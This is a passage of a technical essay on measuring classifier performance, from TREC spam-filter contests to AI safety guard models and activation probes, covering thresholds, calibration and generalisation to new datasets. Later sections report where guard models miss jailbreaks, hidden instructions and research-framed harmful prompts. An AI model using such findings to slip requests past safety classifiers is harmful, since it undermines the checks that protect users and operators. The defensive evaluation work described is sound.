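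Meyer had expected the default version to be the worst of his four entries, because other training methods had beaten it in the SpamBayes team's own tests. Those methods mostly showed no such advantage at TREC. If he had tried the four versions after the corpus was released, he could have picked the default one and reported only its score.

### Combining all 53 filters

In *On-line Spam Filter Fusion* (2006), Lynam and Cormack used the recorded verdicts and scores of the 53 contest filters to calculate how well the filters would have performed in combination. They did this after the contest, with access to every result, which seems to create a risk of overfitting.

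Their simplest method was a vote, in which the combined score is the share of filters that call the message spam. Their second method averages scores, but first it has to put them on a common scale, because a 0.8 from one filter may mean something quite different from a 0.8 from another. For a message to which a filter gives the score s, they calculated

L = ln( (earlier spam scoring s or lower + ε) / (earlier ham scoring s or higher + ε) )

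where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If 600 earlier spam messages scored s or lower and 3 earlier ham messages scored s or higher, L is ln(200), or about 5.3. If a second filter's L for the same message is −0.7, the average is 2.3. An average above zero means spam.

The other two methods learn a weight for each filter from the messages seen so far. One uses logistic regression and the other a support vector machine (SVM), both standard ways of fitting such weights. These are the (1-ROCA)% scores:

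| Corpus | Best single filter | Vote | Average of L | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Mr. X | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| S.B. | 0.231 | 0.115 | 0.193 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| T.M. | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| All combined | 0.051 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.012 |

On all the mail combined, the average of L was two and a half times as good as the best filter, and logistic regression was over four times as good. The vote was just under twice as good on this measure, but at 0.1% ham error it missed 1.66% of the spam, compared with 3.78% for the best filter. The comparison favored the single filters because Lynam and Cormack picked the best one on each corpus after seeing the results.

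A vote is hard to overfit because it has no weights to adjust. Every filter counts once, whatever the corpus looks like, so chance features of the messages can affect only the decision to use a vote in the first place. Lynam and Cormack had already tested voting before TREC, with eight open-source filters. (A vote has no protection against errors that the filters share. If a leftover clue in the forged headers helped most of the filters, it helped their vote too.)

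Ordinary logistic regression performed poorly at weighting the filters, even with very large amounts of mail. It gave some filters negative weights, so a spam verdict from one of them counted as evidence of ham. Lynam and Cormack took this as a near-certain sign of overfitting. They removed the filter with the most negative weight, refitted the rest, and repeated this until no negative weights remained. They also set the weights for each message using only earlier ones, so no message influenced its own score.

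Whether logistic regression beats the vote seems to depend on the amount of mail. Logistic regression easily won on T.M., which has 170,201 messages. On S.B., which has only 775 spam messages, the vote had the better (1-ROCA)%, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, and logistic regression missed less spam at 0.1% ham error.

Lynam and Cormack had used Mr. X's mail to try out methods and settings, and ran only the promising ones on the other corpora. They therefore called the Mr. X results somewhat "cherry picked". The gains on the public and T.M. mail are better evidence, and so is a further experiment in which they chose a group of filters and its weights on one person's mail and tested the group elsewhere:

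| Group | Public | T.M. |
|---|---|---|
| 23 filters chosen on Mr. X | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| 2 filters chosen on Mr. X | 0.016 | 0.094 |
| 14 filters chosen on S.B. | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| 2 filters chosen on S.B. | 0.015 | 0.109 |
| Best single filter | 0.019 | 0.135 |

All these groups beat the best single filter, although for the smallest ones the difference was not significant on every measure. Weights from another person's mailbox worked much better here than Seewald's coefficients had worked for his colleagues. One likely reason is that the filters kept learning from the new mailbox and the calculation of L adapted to it, so only the weights came from elsewhere. None of the groups chosen on Mr. X included the filter with the best individual score. A filter that makes different mistakes from the others can improve a group more than a stronger filter that makes the same ones.

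### TREC 2006, with new mail

The 2006 contest tested filters from nine groups on four new corpora. Two were public, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two held newer mail from Mr. X and S.B. Entrants could tune on the 2005 public corpus as much as they liked, but they again submitted their filters before seeing the test mail. These are the (1-ROCA)% scores of the leading filters, from Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*:

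| Filter | English | Chinese | Mr. X, new mail | S.B., new mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSBF-Lua | 0.054 | 0.0035 | 0.036 | 0.130 |
| Tufts University | 0.060 | 0.0031 | 0.069 | 0.338 |
| Jožef Stefan Institute | 0.061 | 0.0083 | 0.081 | 0.163 |
| CRM114 | 0.114 | 0.0105 | 0.139 | 0.298 |

The Slovenian group had worked mainly on reducing its filter's memory use. The filtering techniques "remained virtually unchanged", according to the group's abstract in NIST's 2006 proceedings, so the 2006 evaluation was close to a test of the 2005 winner on new mail. Cormack described the filter as a strong but not dominant performer. Its scores on the two private mailboxes were similar to or better than the year before (0.069 in 2005 and 0.081 in 2006 on Mr. X, and 0.285 and 0.163 on S.B.), so it lost first place mainly because rivals had improved.

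OSBF-Lua did best on three of the four corpora and came second on the Chinese one. Cormack thought it had a slight advantage but wanted further experiments before calling the differences among the top three significant. The ranking also depended on how quickly the filters received the correct labels. When the software delayed the labels, usually by several hundred messages, the Slovenian filter did marginally better on Mr. X, at 0.063 against 0.065.

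### Did OSBF-Lua's author tune it on the 2005 corpus?

Fidelis Assis, who had been on the CRM114 team in 2005, wrote OSBF-Lua. Like CRM114, it uses pairs of words. It gives each pair a weight of (5 − d)^(5 − d), where d is the number of words between the two, so neighbouring words get 3,125 and words with three others between them get 4. Under its new training method, the filter is trained on a message if the verdict was wrong or nearly wrong. It is then trained again on the header alone, and this repeats while the score is near the threshold and has moved by less than a set amount, up to a maximum number of repetitions.

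Assis writes in *OSBF-Lua* that he found those limits by experiment. In a magazine article of the same title (Assis, 2007), he adds that he developed the training method during his experiments for TREC 2006 and also found the weighting formula by experiment. He does not say in either publication which messages he used.

The 2005 public corpus is the obvious candidate for the source of the training limits. Assis used it to measure his progress, reporting a (1-ROCA)% of 0.019 for the 2005 version, 0.016 for one from early 2006 and 0.010 for the version he entered in TREC 2006. He attributed the first improvement to better tuning of a factor that reduces the influence of features about equally common in ham and spam. The 0.019 came from an extra evaluation by Cormack; the best official score for CRM114 on that corpus was 0.042. The filter's script for TREC-style corpora, in DragonFly BSD's *Script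 for training with TREC compatible corpora*, also has a block of settings labelled "Experimental constants". This evidence makes some tuning on the 2005 mail likely, but it doesn't prove that any particular constant came from it.

Results on new mail give a rough idea of how much such tuning could have inflated the score. OSBF-Lua did more than five times worse on the 2006 English corpus (0.054) than on the 2005 public corpus (0.010). But the Slovenian filter, whose developers had built it without the 2005 corpus, also did about three times worse, going from 0.019 to 0.061. Most of OSBF-Lua's decline therefore probably came from the change of mail.

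Comparing the two filters directly removes much of that effect. On the 2005 corpus, the Slovenian filter's score was 1.9 times OSBF-Lua's. On the new corpora, the ratio was 1.1 in English, 2.4 in Chinese, 2.2 on Mr. X and 1.3 on S.B., with a geometric mean of about 1.7. Most of OSBF-Lua's lead carried over, so overfitting to the 2005 messages can't explain most of it. The estimate is imprecise, because OSBF-Lua's interval on the English mail alone runs from 0.034 to 0.085.

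Database size mattered much more on the 2005 corpus than on the newer ones. Assis compared databases of 92 MB and 2.2 MB for storing what the filter had learned. The larger one cut (1-ROCA)% from 0.022 to 0.010 on the 2005 corpus, but only from 0.058 to 0.054 on the English mail of 2006, and made no visible difference on the Chinese mail. The 2005 corpus may have needed more room because it has more messages than either of the others. A developer with only that corpus would have overestimated the value of a large database for a smaller mailbox.

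According to NetBSD's package description, *OSBF lua*, OSBF-Lua had the best filtering performance in TREC 2006 and again in the CEAS 2008 Live Spam Filter Challenge, which used fresh mail.

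## A threshold set on one corpus and used on another

A filter can score almost all the spam in a new mailbox above almost all the ham and still let most of the spam through. This happens when its threshold was set on other mail, where spam scored higher.

The table uses Cormack and Lynam's published figures to show how two of the TREC 2005 filters did on each corpus at their own fixed thresholds. The last column gives how much spam each filter would have missed with its threshold reset on that corpus to lose 0.1% of the ham.

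| Filter | Corpus | Ham lost | Spam missed | Spam missed after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | Public | 0.01% | 10.47% | 3.41% |
| Bogofilter | Mr. X | 0.08% | 6.51% | 3.90% |
| Bogofilter | S.B. | 0.00% | 73.03% | 30.97% |
| Bogofilter | T.M. | 0.11% | 18.41% | 19.86% |
| SpamAssassin, out of the box | Public | 0.06% | 39.51% | 31.31% |
| SpamAssassin, out of the box | Mr. X | 0.02% | 11.70% | 4.97% |
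| SpamAssassin, out of the box | S.B. | 0.02% | 72.13% | 68.26% |

On S.B.'s mail the two filters look about equally bad at their own thresholds, missing 566 and 559 of the 775 spam messages. After the reset, Bogofilter would have missed 240 and SpamAssassin 529. Bogofilter's threshold was far too high for this mailbox, while SpamAssassin had scored most of the spam below some of the ham, which no threshold can fix. The reset figures are rough because 0.1% of S.B.'s ham is only six messages. They also overstate how well the filters would perform, because the new thresholds were chosen using the test mail's correct labels.

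A fixed threshold can also be too low. The Slovenian filter that won on the public mail marked 0.23% of the ham there as spam, but 1.52% of Mr. X's ham, or about 137 messages.

One cause is the mix of ham and spam that a filter learns from. Cormack and Lynam's tests on random subsets of the public mail show the effect on a version of dbacl, with the source of the mail held constant:

| Mail used | Share of spam | Ham lost | Spam missed |
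|---|---|---|---|
| All ham, a quarter of the spam | 25% | 0.16% | 4.33% |
| All ham, half the spam | 40% | 0.28% | 1.95% |
| Everything | 57% | 0.41% | 0.90% |
| Half the ham, all spam | 73% | 0.85% | 0.58% |
| A quarter of the ham, all spam | 84% | 1.68% | 0.31% |

As dbacl processed more spam, it classified messages as spam more often, and its ham losses rose tenfold. Bogofilter likewise missed the least spam on Mr. X's mail, where spam was most common. But the proportion of spam can't explain the difference in Bogofilter's results on S.B. and T.M., which were both about 11% spam. Bogofilter had far fewer spam messages to learn from in S.B.'s mailbox.

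### When moving the threshold helps

Suppose every message in a new mailbox scores two points lower than it would have in the old one. A threshold of 5 then acts like a threshold of 7, and lowering it to 3 fully corrects the problem. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this threshold shift and distinguishes it from ranking collapse, in which harmful examples no longer score above harmless ones.

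That study tested safety classifiers for combined images and text on two public benchmarks. A threshold that gave a 5% false alarm rate on one benchmark gave up to 79.5% on the other. Resetting the threshold on the second benchmark's harmless examples brought the rate back to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 cases. This was almost guaranteed, because the study set and tested the threshold on the same examples. The reset did not change how the classifiers ranked examples, so they still could not separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

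Therefore, even when the false-alarm rate is back on target, the developer still needs harmful examples from the new source to measure how many the classifier catches.

### The share of harmful prompts

The winner of a comparison can change even if both classifiers' error rates stay the same. Suppose classifier A catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones, while classifier B catches 70% and flags 0.1%.

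On a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, A flags 900 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. B flags 700 and 1.

A: precision = 900/910 = 0.989, F1 = 2 × 0.989 × 0.9 / (0.989 + 0.9) = 0.94

B: precision = 700/701 = 0.999, F1 = 2 × 0.999 × 0.7 / (0.999 + 0.7) = 0.82

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, so a million prompts contain 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless ones. A flags 900 of the harmful prompts and 9,990 of the harmless ones, while B flags 700 of the harmful prompts and 999 of the harmless ones.

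A: precision = 900/10,890 = 0.083, F1 = 2 × 0.083 × 0.9 / (0.083 + 0.9) = 0.15

B: precision = 700/1,699 = 0.412, F1 = 2 × 0.412 × 0.7 / (0.412 + 0.7) = 0.52

To find where the lead changes hands, let t be the share of harmful prompts caught, f the share of harmless prompts flagged, and o the number of harmless prompts for each harmful one. Then

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + o·f)

Setting 1.8/(1.9 + 0.01·o) equal to 1.4/(1.7 + 0.001·o) gives o = 32.8. B leads whenever fewer than about 3% of prompts are harmful.

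B's higher F1 doesn't make it the better choice for every operator. Per million prompts, A catches 200 more harmful ones than B but raises 8,991 more false alarms, or about 45 for each extra catch. That is a bad trade-off if each false alarm blocks a legitimate request, but possibly a good one if it only triggers a second, more careful check.

A and B could even be the same classifier at two thresholds. A benchmark that compares guard models by F1 at their default thresholds may therefore be measuring differences in those thresholds.

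### Scores read as probabilities

Many guard models use a threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found this a poor choice for two of them, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, whose F1 was highest at around 0.1.

Even for a classifier whose scores are true probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 is usually too high for F1. F1 equals twice the number of harmful prompts caught, divided by the number of harmful prompts plus the number flagged. Flagging one more prompt, which has probability p of being harmful, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the best F1. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 should use a threshold of 0.4. If scores were true probabilities, F1 would peak at a threshold near 0.1 only for a classifier whose best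 F1 was about 0.2, so these two guard models probably gave scores well below the true probabilities.

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applied to guard models. An evaluator sorts N verdicts into M groups by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

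ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of verdicts in group m. Suppose a guard model gives 100 verdicts in two groups. The first group has 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them (0.85) are right. The second has 40 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.70, and 30 of them (0.75) are right. The model's error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

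*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard, the best-calibrated guard model it tested. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. Qwen3Guard also made considerably more errors with over 90% confidence. Such errors matter most if an operator acts automatically on confident verdicts.

Good calibration on a benchmark does not carry over to traffic with a different share of harmful prompts. Suppose half the benchmark prompts are harmful, and a prompt that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being harmful. That score is then nine times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones. If only one prompt in 1,000 in the traffic is harmful, the odds that a prompt with that score is harmful are 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009, which is a chance of about 0.9%. This calculation optimistically assumes that harmful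 prompts in the traffic resemble those in the benchmark, and that the same is true of harmless prompts.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured what happens when a threshold set on tidy benchmark prompts is used on real ones. They tested four detectors that look for signs of harmful intent in a language model's internal computations, along with a simpler method that uses only the text. Each ran on four open chat models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

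Each threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training language models. It was then applied to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of what people typed to chatbots. A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5% of the prompts.

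Each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, so chance alone could produce false-alarm rates of up to about 9%, but most combinations had higher rates. MTK's threshold gave fewer false alarms when it was set on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Thresholds also transferred better between the two collections of real prompts than from Dolly to either.

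Resetting the thresholds on real prompts greatly reduced detection. For a simple linear classifier on the chat model Vicuna, average detection over twelve sets of attack prompts fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Much of the higher rate had come from a loose original threshold, which also flagged 16.4% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

On a new corpus, the false-alarm rate can be higher or lower than the one the threshold was set for. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) used general image-and-text models as safety classifiers by asking them whether content was unsafe. It set thresholds to allow at most 5% false alarms on training data. On another benchmark, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 27.0% across models when scores were averaged over different wordings of the question, and from 0.4% to 52.1% with one selected wording per model.

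### Figures from production systems

The most direct published measurements on live traffic come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set the thresholds of two early versions to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public corpus. On Anthropic's own traffic, one version refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, an almost twofold difference.

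The final version refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the system that Anthropic described in 2025. But their own rebuilt version of that older design refused 0.073%, so most of the fall probably did not come from the new architecture.

These are refusal rates, and the paper does not report how many of the refusals were mistakes. A rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million queries, so at most 500 queries per million were wrongly refused. If 100 of the million queries were harmful and the system caught 90, then 410 of the refusals would be wrong. If 500 were harmful and it caught 450, only 50 would be wrong. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without knowing what share of queries was harmful.

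An overall rate can also hide a group of users who are refused far more often, as SpamAssassin's overall ham error hid its trouble with Japanese mail. The earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Similarly, when Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers with thresholds matched on WildChat, the one that read Claude's internal activity flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others.

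Google DeepMind has published more detail about errors, but on test sets. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold on one set of prompts and tested it on prompts of other kinds. The threshold minimised

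(50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × miss rate on attacks) / 55

Under this formula, raising the false alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point is acceptable only if it cuts the miss rate by more than a full point. The formula weighs rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, one missed attack counts about as much as 100 false alarms. Classifier A raises only 45 extra false alarms for each extra attack it catches, so it would beat B.

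Some test prompts were about 900,000 tokens (pieces of words) long, far longer than any used to train most of the probes or to set the thresholds. One probe's false alarm rate rose from 1.12% on short ordinary prompts to 82.14% on these long ones. The rate for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%. That probe also flagged 6.71% of short harmless questions about security, an error they considered acceptable if occasional. Their findings informed the probes Google put into Gemini, but these percentages are not the deployed system's error rates.

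OpenAI's documents are harder to use for this purpose. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the two guard models F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9% on ToxicChat, but no false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. It also says that OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard examines. The combined system's errors depend on the thresholds at both stages, so one model's F1 score can't measure them.

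OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The tests also left out the classifiers that surround the model in use. OpenAI calls the thresholds for its monitor of misaligned model actions "conservative" but gives no number. The card's account of safeguards is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI removed details partly because they could help attackers. That risk is a good reason to withhold a threshold, but a weaker reason to withhold the share of ordinary requests that a system wrongly blocks.

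### What an average over thresholds leaves out

Threshold-free measures such as (1-ROCA)% avoid several of these problems. An operator can change a threshold in seconds, so a classifier shouldn't rank lower because of a poor default. On S.B.'s mail, (1-ROCA)% was about four times as high for out-of-the-box SpamAssassin as for Bogofilter, though their miss rates were nearly equal. Unlike F1, (1-ROCA)% also does not depend, on average, on the proportion of harmful items in the test.

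The objection is that an operator usually needs a very low false-alarm rate, and such rates cover only a tiny part of the area under the ROC curve. A classifier could catch no harmful prompts until it flagged 1% of harmless ones, and catch every harmful prompt from there on. Its area would be 0.99 out of 1, but it would be useless to an operator who could tolerate flagging only 0.5% of harmless prompts.

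POPFile, another open-source filter in the TREC contest, came close to this. Its (1-ROCA)% was 0.325 on the public mail and 0.326 on Mr. X's. With its threshold set to lose 0.1% of ham, it would have missed 7.35% of the public spam and 86.94% of Mr. X's. Yet at its own threshold, which lost 0.96% of Mr. X's ham, it missed only 0.49% of his spam.

The best detector can change as well. On Llama 3, Tehabsim and colleagues found an average area of 0.962 for MTK and 0.938 for the linear classifier. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms on real prompts, MTK caught an average of 17.4% of attacks and the linear classifier 41.6%, the highest of any internal detector. They recommend reporting detection at a stated low false-alarm rate, along with the false-alarm rate measured on realistic traffic, and keeping the area as a secondary measure.

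Following this advice takes a lot of harmless data. POPFile's 86.94% depends on the nine or so highest-scoring messages among Mr. X's 9,038 ham. Tehabsim and colleagues checked their false-alarm rates on 500 real prompts, so a rate of 1% is five prompts. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a standard error one-tenth that size, an evaluator needs about 100 false alarms, or about 100,000 harmless prompts.

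## Safety classifiers tested on datasets they were not trained on

Resetting a threshold does not help if a classifier relies on features that no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A developer with several datasets can check for this by training on all but one of them and testing on the one left out. Seewald did a small version of this check when he tested on his colleagues' mail.

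### Recognising the source instead of the harm

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmless emails from a company archive and 1,000 harmful prompts from a safety benchmark. Every email starts with the word "Subject", and none of the harmful prompts does. A classifier could then use a single rule, labeling anything that starts with "Subject" as harmless and everything else as harmful. If the developer trains on a random 80% of the examples and tests on the other 20%, this rule gets all 400 test examples right.

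A new dataset contains 500 ordinary questions and 500 emails with hidden harmful instructions. The rule flags every question and none of the emails, so its accuracy is zero.

The word "Subject" is a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts the label within one dataset only because of how people collected the data. Cormack and Lynam had searched the altered headers of the public TREC corpus for such clues.

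### Linear probes and 17 left-out datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for this problem in linear probes. A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at every layer. A linear probe works like Stern's perceptron, with these activations in place of SpamAssassin's rules. It multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Fomin took 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, at the end of the user's message. Training adjusts only the probe's coefficients, not the language model.

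The prompts came from 18 public datasets. Fomin merged two sets of attempts to extract a password, which left 17 for testing:

| Labels | Datasets | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful | AdvBench, HarmBench, InjecAgent, LLMail, Mosscap, Yanismiraoui | 23,120 |
| All harmless | Enron, OpenOrca, Dolly, 10k Prompts, SoftAge | 40,922 |
| Both | BIPIA, WildJailbreak, Jayavibhav, Qualifire, Deepset, SafeGuard | 40,992 |

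For 11 of the 17, a classifier that recognises the dataset knows the label.

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained a probe on 16 of the 17 datasets and used it to score every prompt in the remaining one. Fomin repeated this with a new probe each time until each dataset had been the test set once.

Ordinary cross-validation, which puts prompts from every dataset into both training and test sets, gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.996. Testing on whole datasets left out of training gave 0.912. TREC's measure, (1-ROCA)%, therefore rose from 0.4 to 8.8, meaning that the share of positive-negative prompt pairs ranked in the wrong order was 22 times as large.

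Six datasets came with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy at a threshold of 0.5:

| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
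| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

On Enron's harmless emails, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, possibly because many of the emails remaining in the training data came from LLMail and BIPIA, which consist mostly or entirely of attacks. The 2.5-point gap on Deepset means little, because it amounts to about three of the 116 prompts in the official test set.

The overall figure of 8.4 points mixes two problems. A dataset with only one label has no pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to compare, so Fomin pooled the scores of all 17 probes. Many pairs therefore compare a harmful prompt scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another. If the first probe gives lower scores than the second, the pair can be ranked in the wrong order even though each probe ranks its own dataset well.

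But ranking was poor on some datasets. Among datasets with both labels, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA (random guessing would score 0.5). On Jayavibhav, the best possible threshold would have raised F1 by less than one point.

Fomin repeated the comparison on three other language models:

| Language model | Area, cross-validation | Area, dataset left out |
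|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The Llama probe ranked last in cross-validation, by a tiny margin. When whole datasets were left out of training, it came second, well ahead of both Qwen probes. The probes also differed widely on individual datasets, which the averages don't show. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

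### How new is a left-out dataset?

Accuracy on a left-out dataset depends on what remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, and their prompts produce similar activations. Average accuracy on the two was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time, but 44.6% when he left out both together. Some harmless prompts also appeared word for word in more than one dataset, so parts of a left-out dataset were already in the training data.

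A left-out dataset can also be too different from the training datasets to be a fair test. If its authors call a prompt harmful but the training datasets' authors would call it harmless, the classifier loses accuracy by applying the definition it learned.

The left-out datasets can become tuning data. For each language model, Fomin chose the layer and token position with the best leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so the reported results are probably a little too good. The choice of layer can matter a lot on a single dataset. On BIPIA, accuracy was 63.1% with Llama's last layer and 7.4% with layer 19. Applying Cawley and Talbot's remedy here would mean leaving out a second dataset inside each round and using it to choose the layer.

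Fomin also warns that the test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the classifier. The test can't give the error rate on an operator's traffic either, unless one of the datasets resembles that traffic.

### Did shortcuts cause the gap?

A single activation usually has no clear meaning, so Fomin looked for shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that converts the activations h₁ to hₙ into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any given token:

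zⱼ = max(0, cⱼ + vⱼ₁h₁ + vⱼ₂h₂ + … + vⱼₙhₙ)

The one for Llama has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or email formatting, and researchers can identify that concept by reading the texts that activate the feature most.

Fomin trained a probe on these features and then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. To calculate a feature's retention, divide its coefficient in each retrained probe by its coefficient in the original probe and take the smallest result. Suppose a coefficient is 4.0 with all the data, 3.8 without dataset A and 0.12 without dataset B. The ratios are 0.95 and 0.03, so retention is 0.03, and nearly all of the feature's influence comes from dataset B.

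Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counted these as shortcuts. The cut-off is arbitrary. A cut-off of 0.3 would give 14%, and 0.7 would give 56%. Six of the 14 fired at least one and a half times as often on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have passed a simple check of firing rates.

Fomin tested whether shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets by removing all 14 of them. The average area on the mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop.

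The problem may be that the information identifying a dataset overlaps with the information about harm. If a dataset consists entirely of attempts to extract a password, the topic that identifies the dataset also makes its prompts harmful. A classifier trained to name the dataset from the autoencoder's features was right 96.6% of the time. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the datasets, accuracy on left-out data fell by 1.75 points overall. It rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Six other remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, changed overall accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

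### Existing guard models on the same prompts

Fomin also tested two of Meta's guard models, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and asked Llama-3.1-8B directly whether each prompt was safe. The table compares the share of harmful prompts each model caught with the share the leave-one-dataset-out probe caught at the same false-alarm rate.

| Classifier | False alarms | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Password extraction |
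|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

(A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules.) According to the paper, the probes "substantially outperform" these systems, which is true of most categories at the two higher false-alarm rates. At the 0.4% rate, PromptGuard 2 caught more than the probes in three of the four categories.

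The comparison also favours the probe. Fomin set the probe's thresholds on the harmless test prompts, and its training data usually included other datasets with the same kind of attack. Meta designed both guard models for conversations, not for instructions hidden in documents.

Fomin could not leave a dataset out of these guard models' training data, because that would have meant retraining them. Someone who has only the finished model needs to test it on prompts that its developers cannot have used.

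### Young's 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a request as business or academic research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that it generalised best.

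The public and new sets have very different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. The new set has 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, while the label totals imply that the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless. A guard model that allowed every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 31 points even though it behaved the same way on both.

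Young's figures make it possible to estimate accuracy on the harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard was right on 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 767. It was right on 49 of the new prompts, at most 10 of which were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful ones. That leaves 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Guard model | Drop in accuracy, all prompts | Harmful public prompts right | Harmful new prompts right |
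|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 points | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The mix of labels does not explain Qwen3Guard's large drop, but it explains almost all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop, because that model allowed most prompts regardless of their label.

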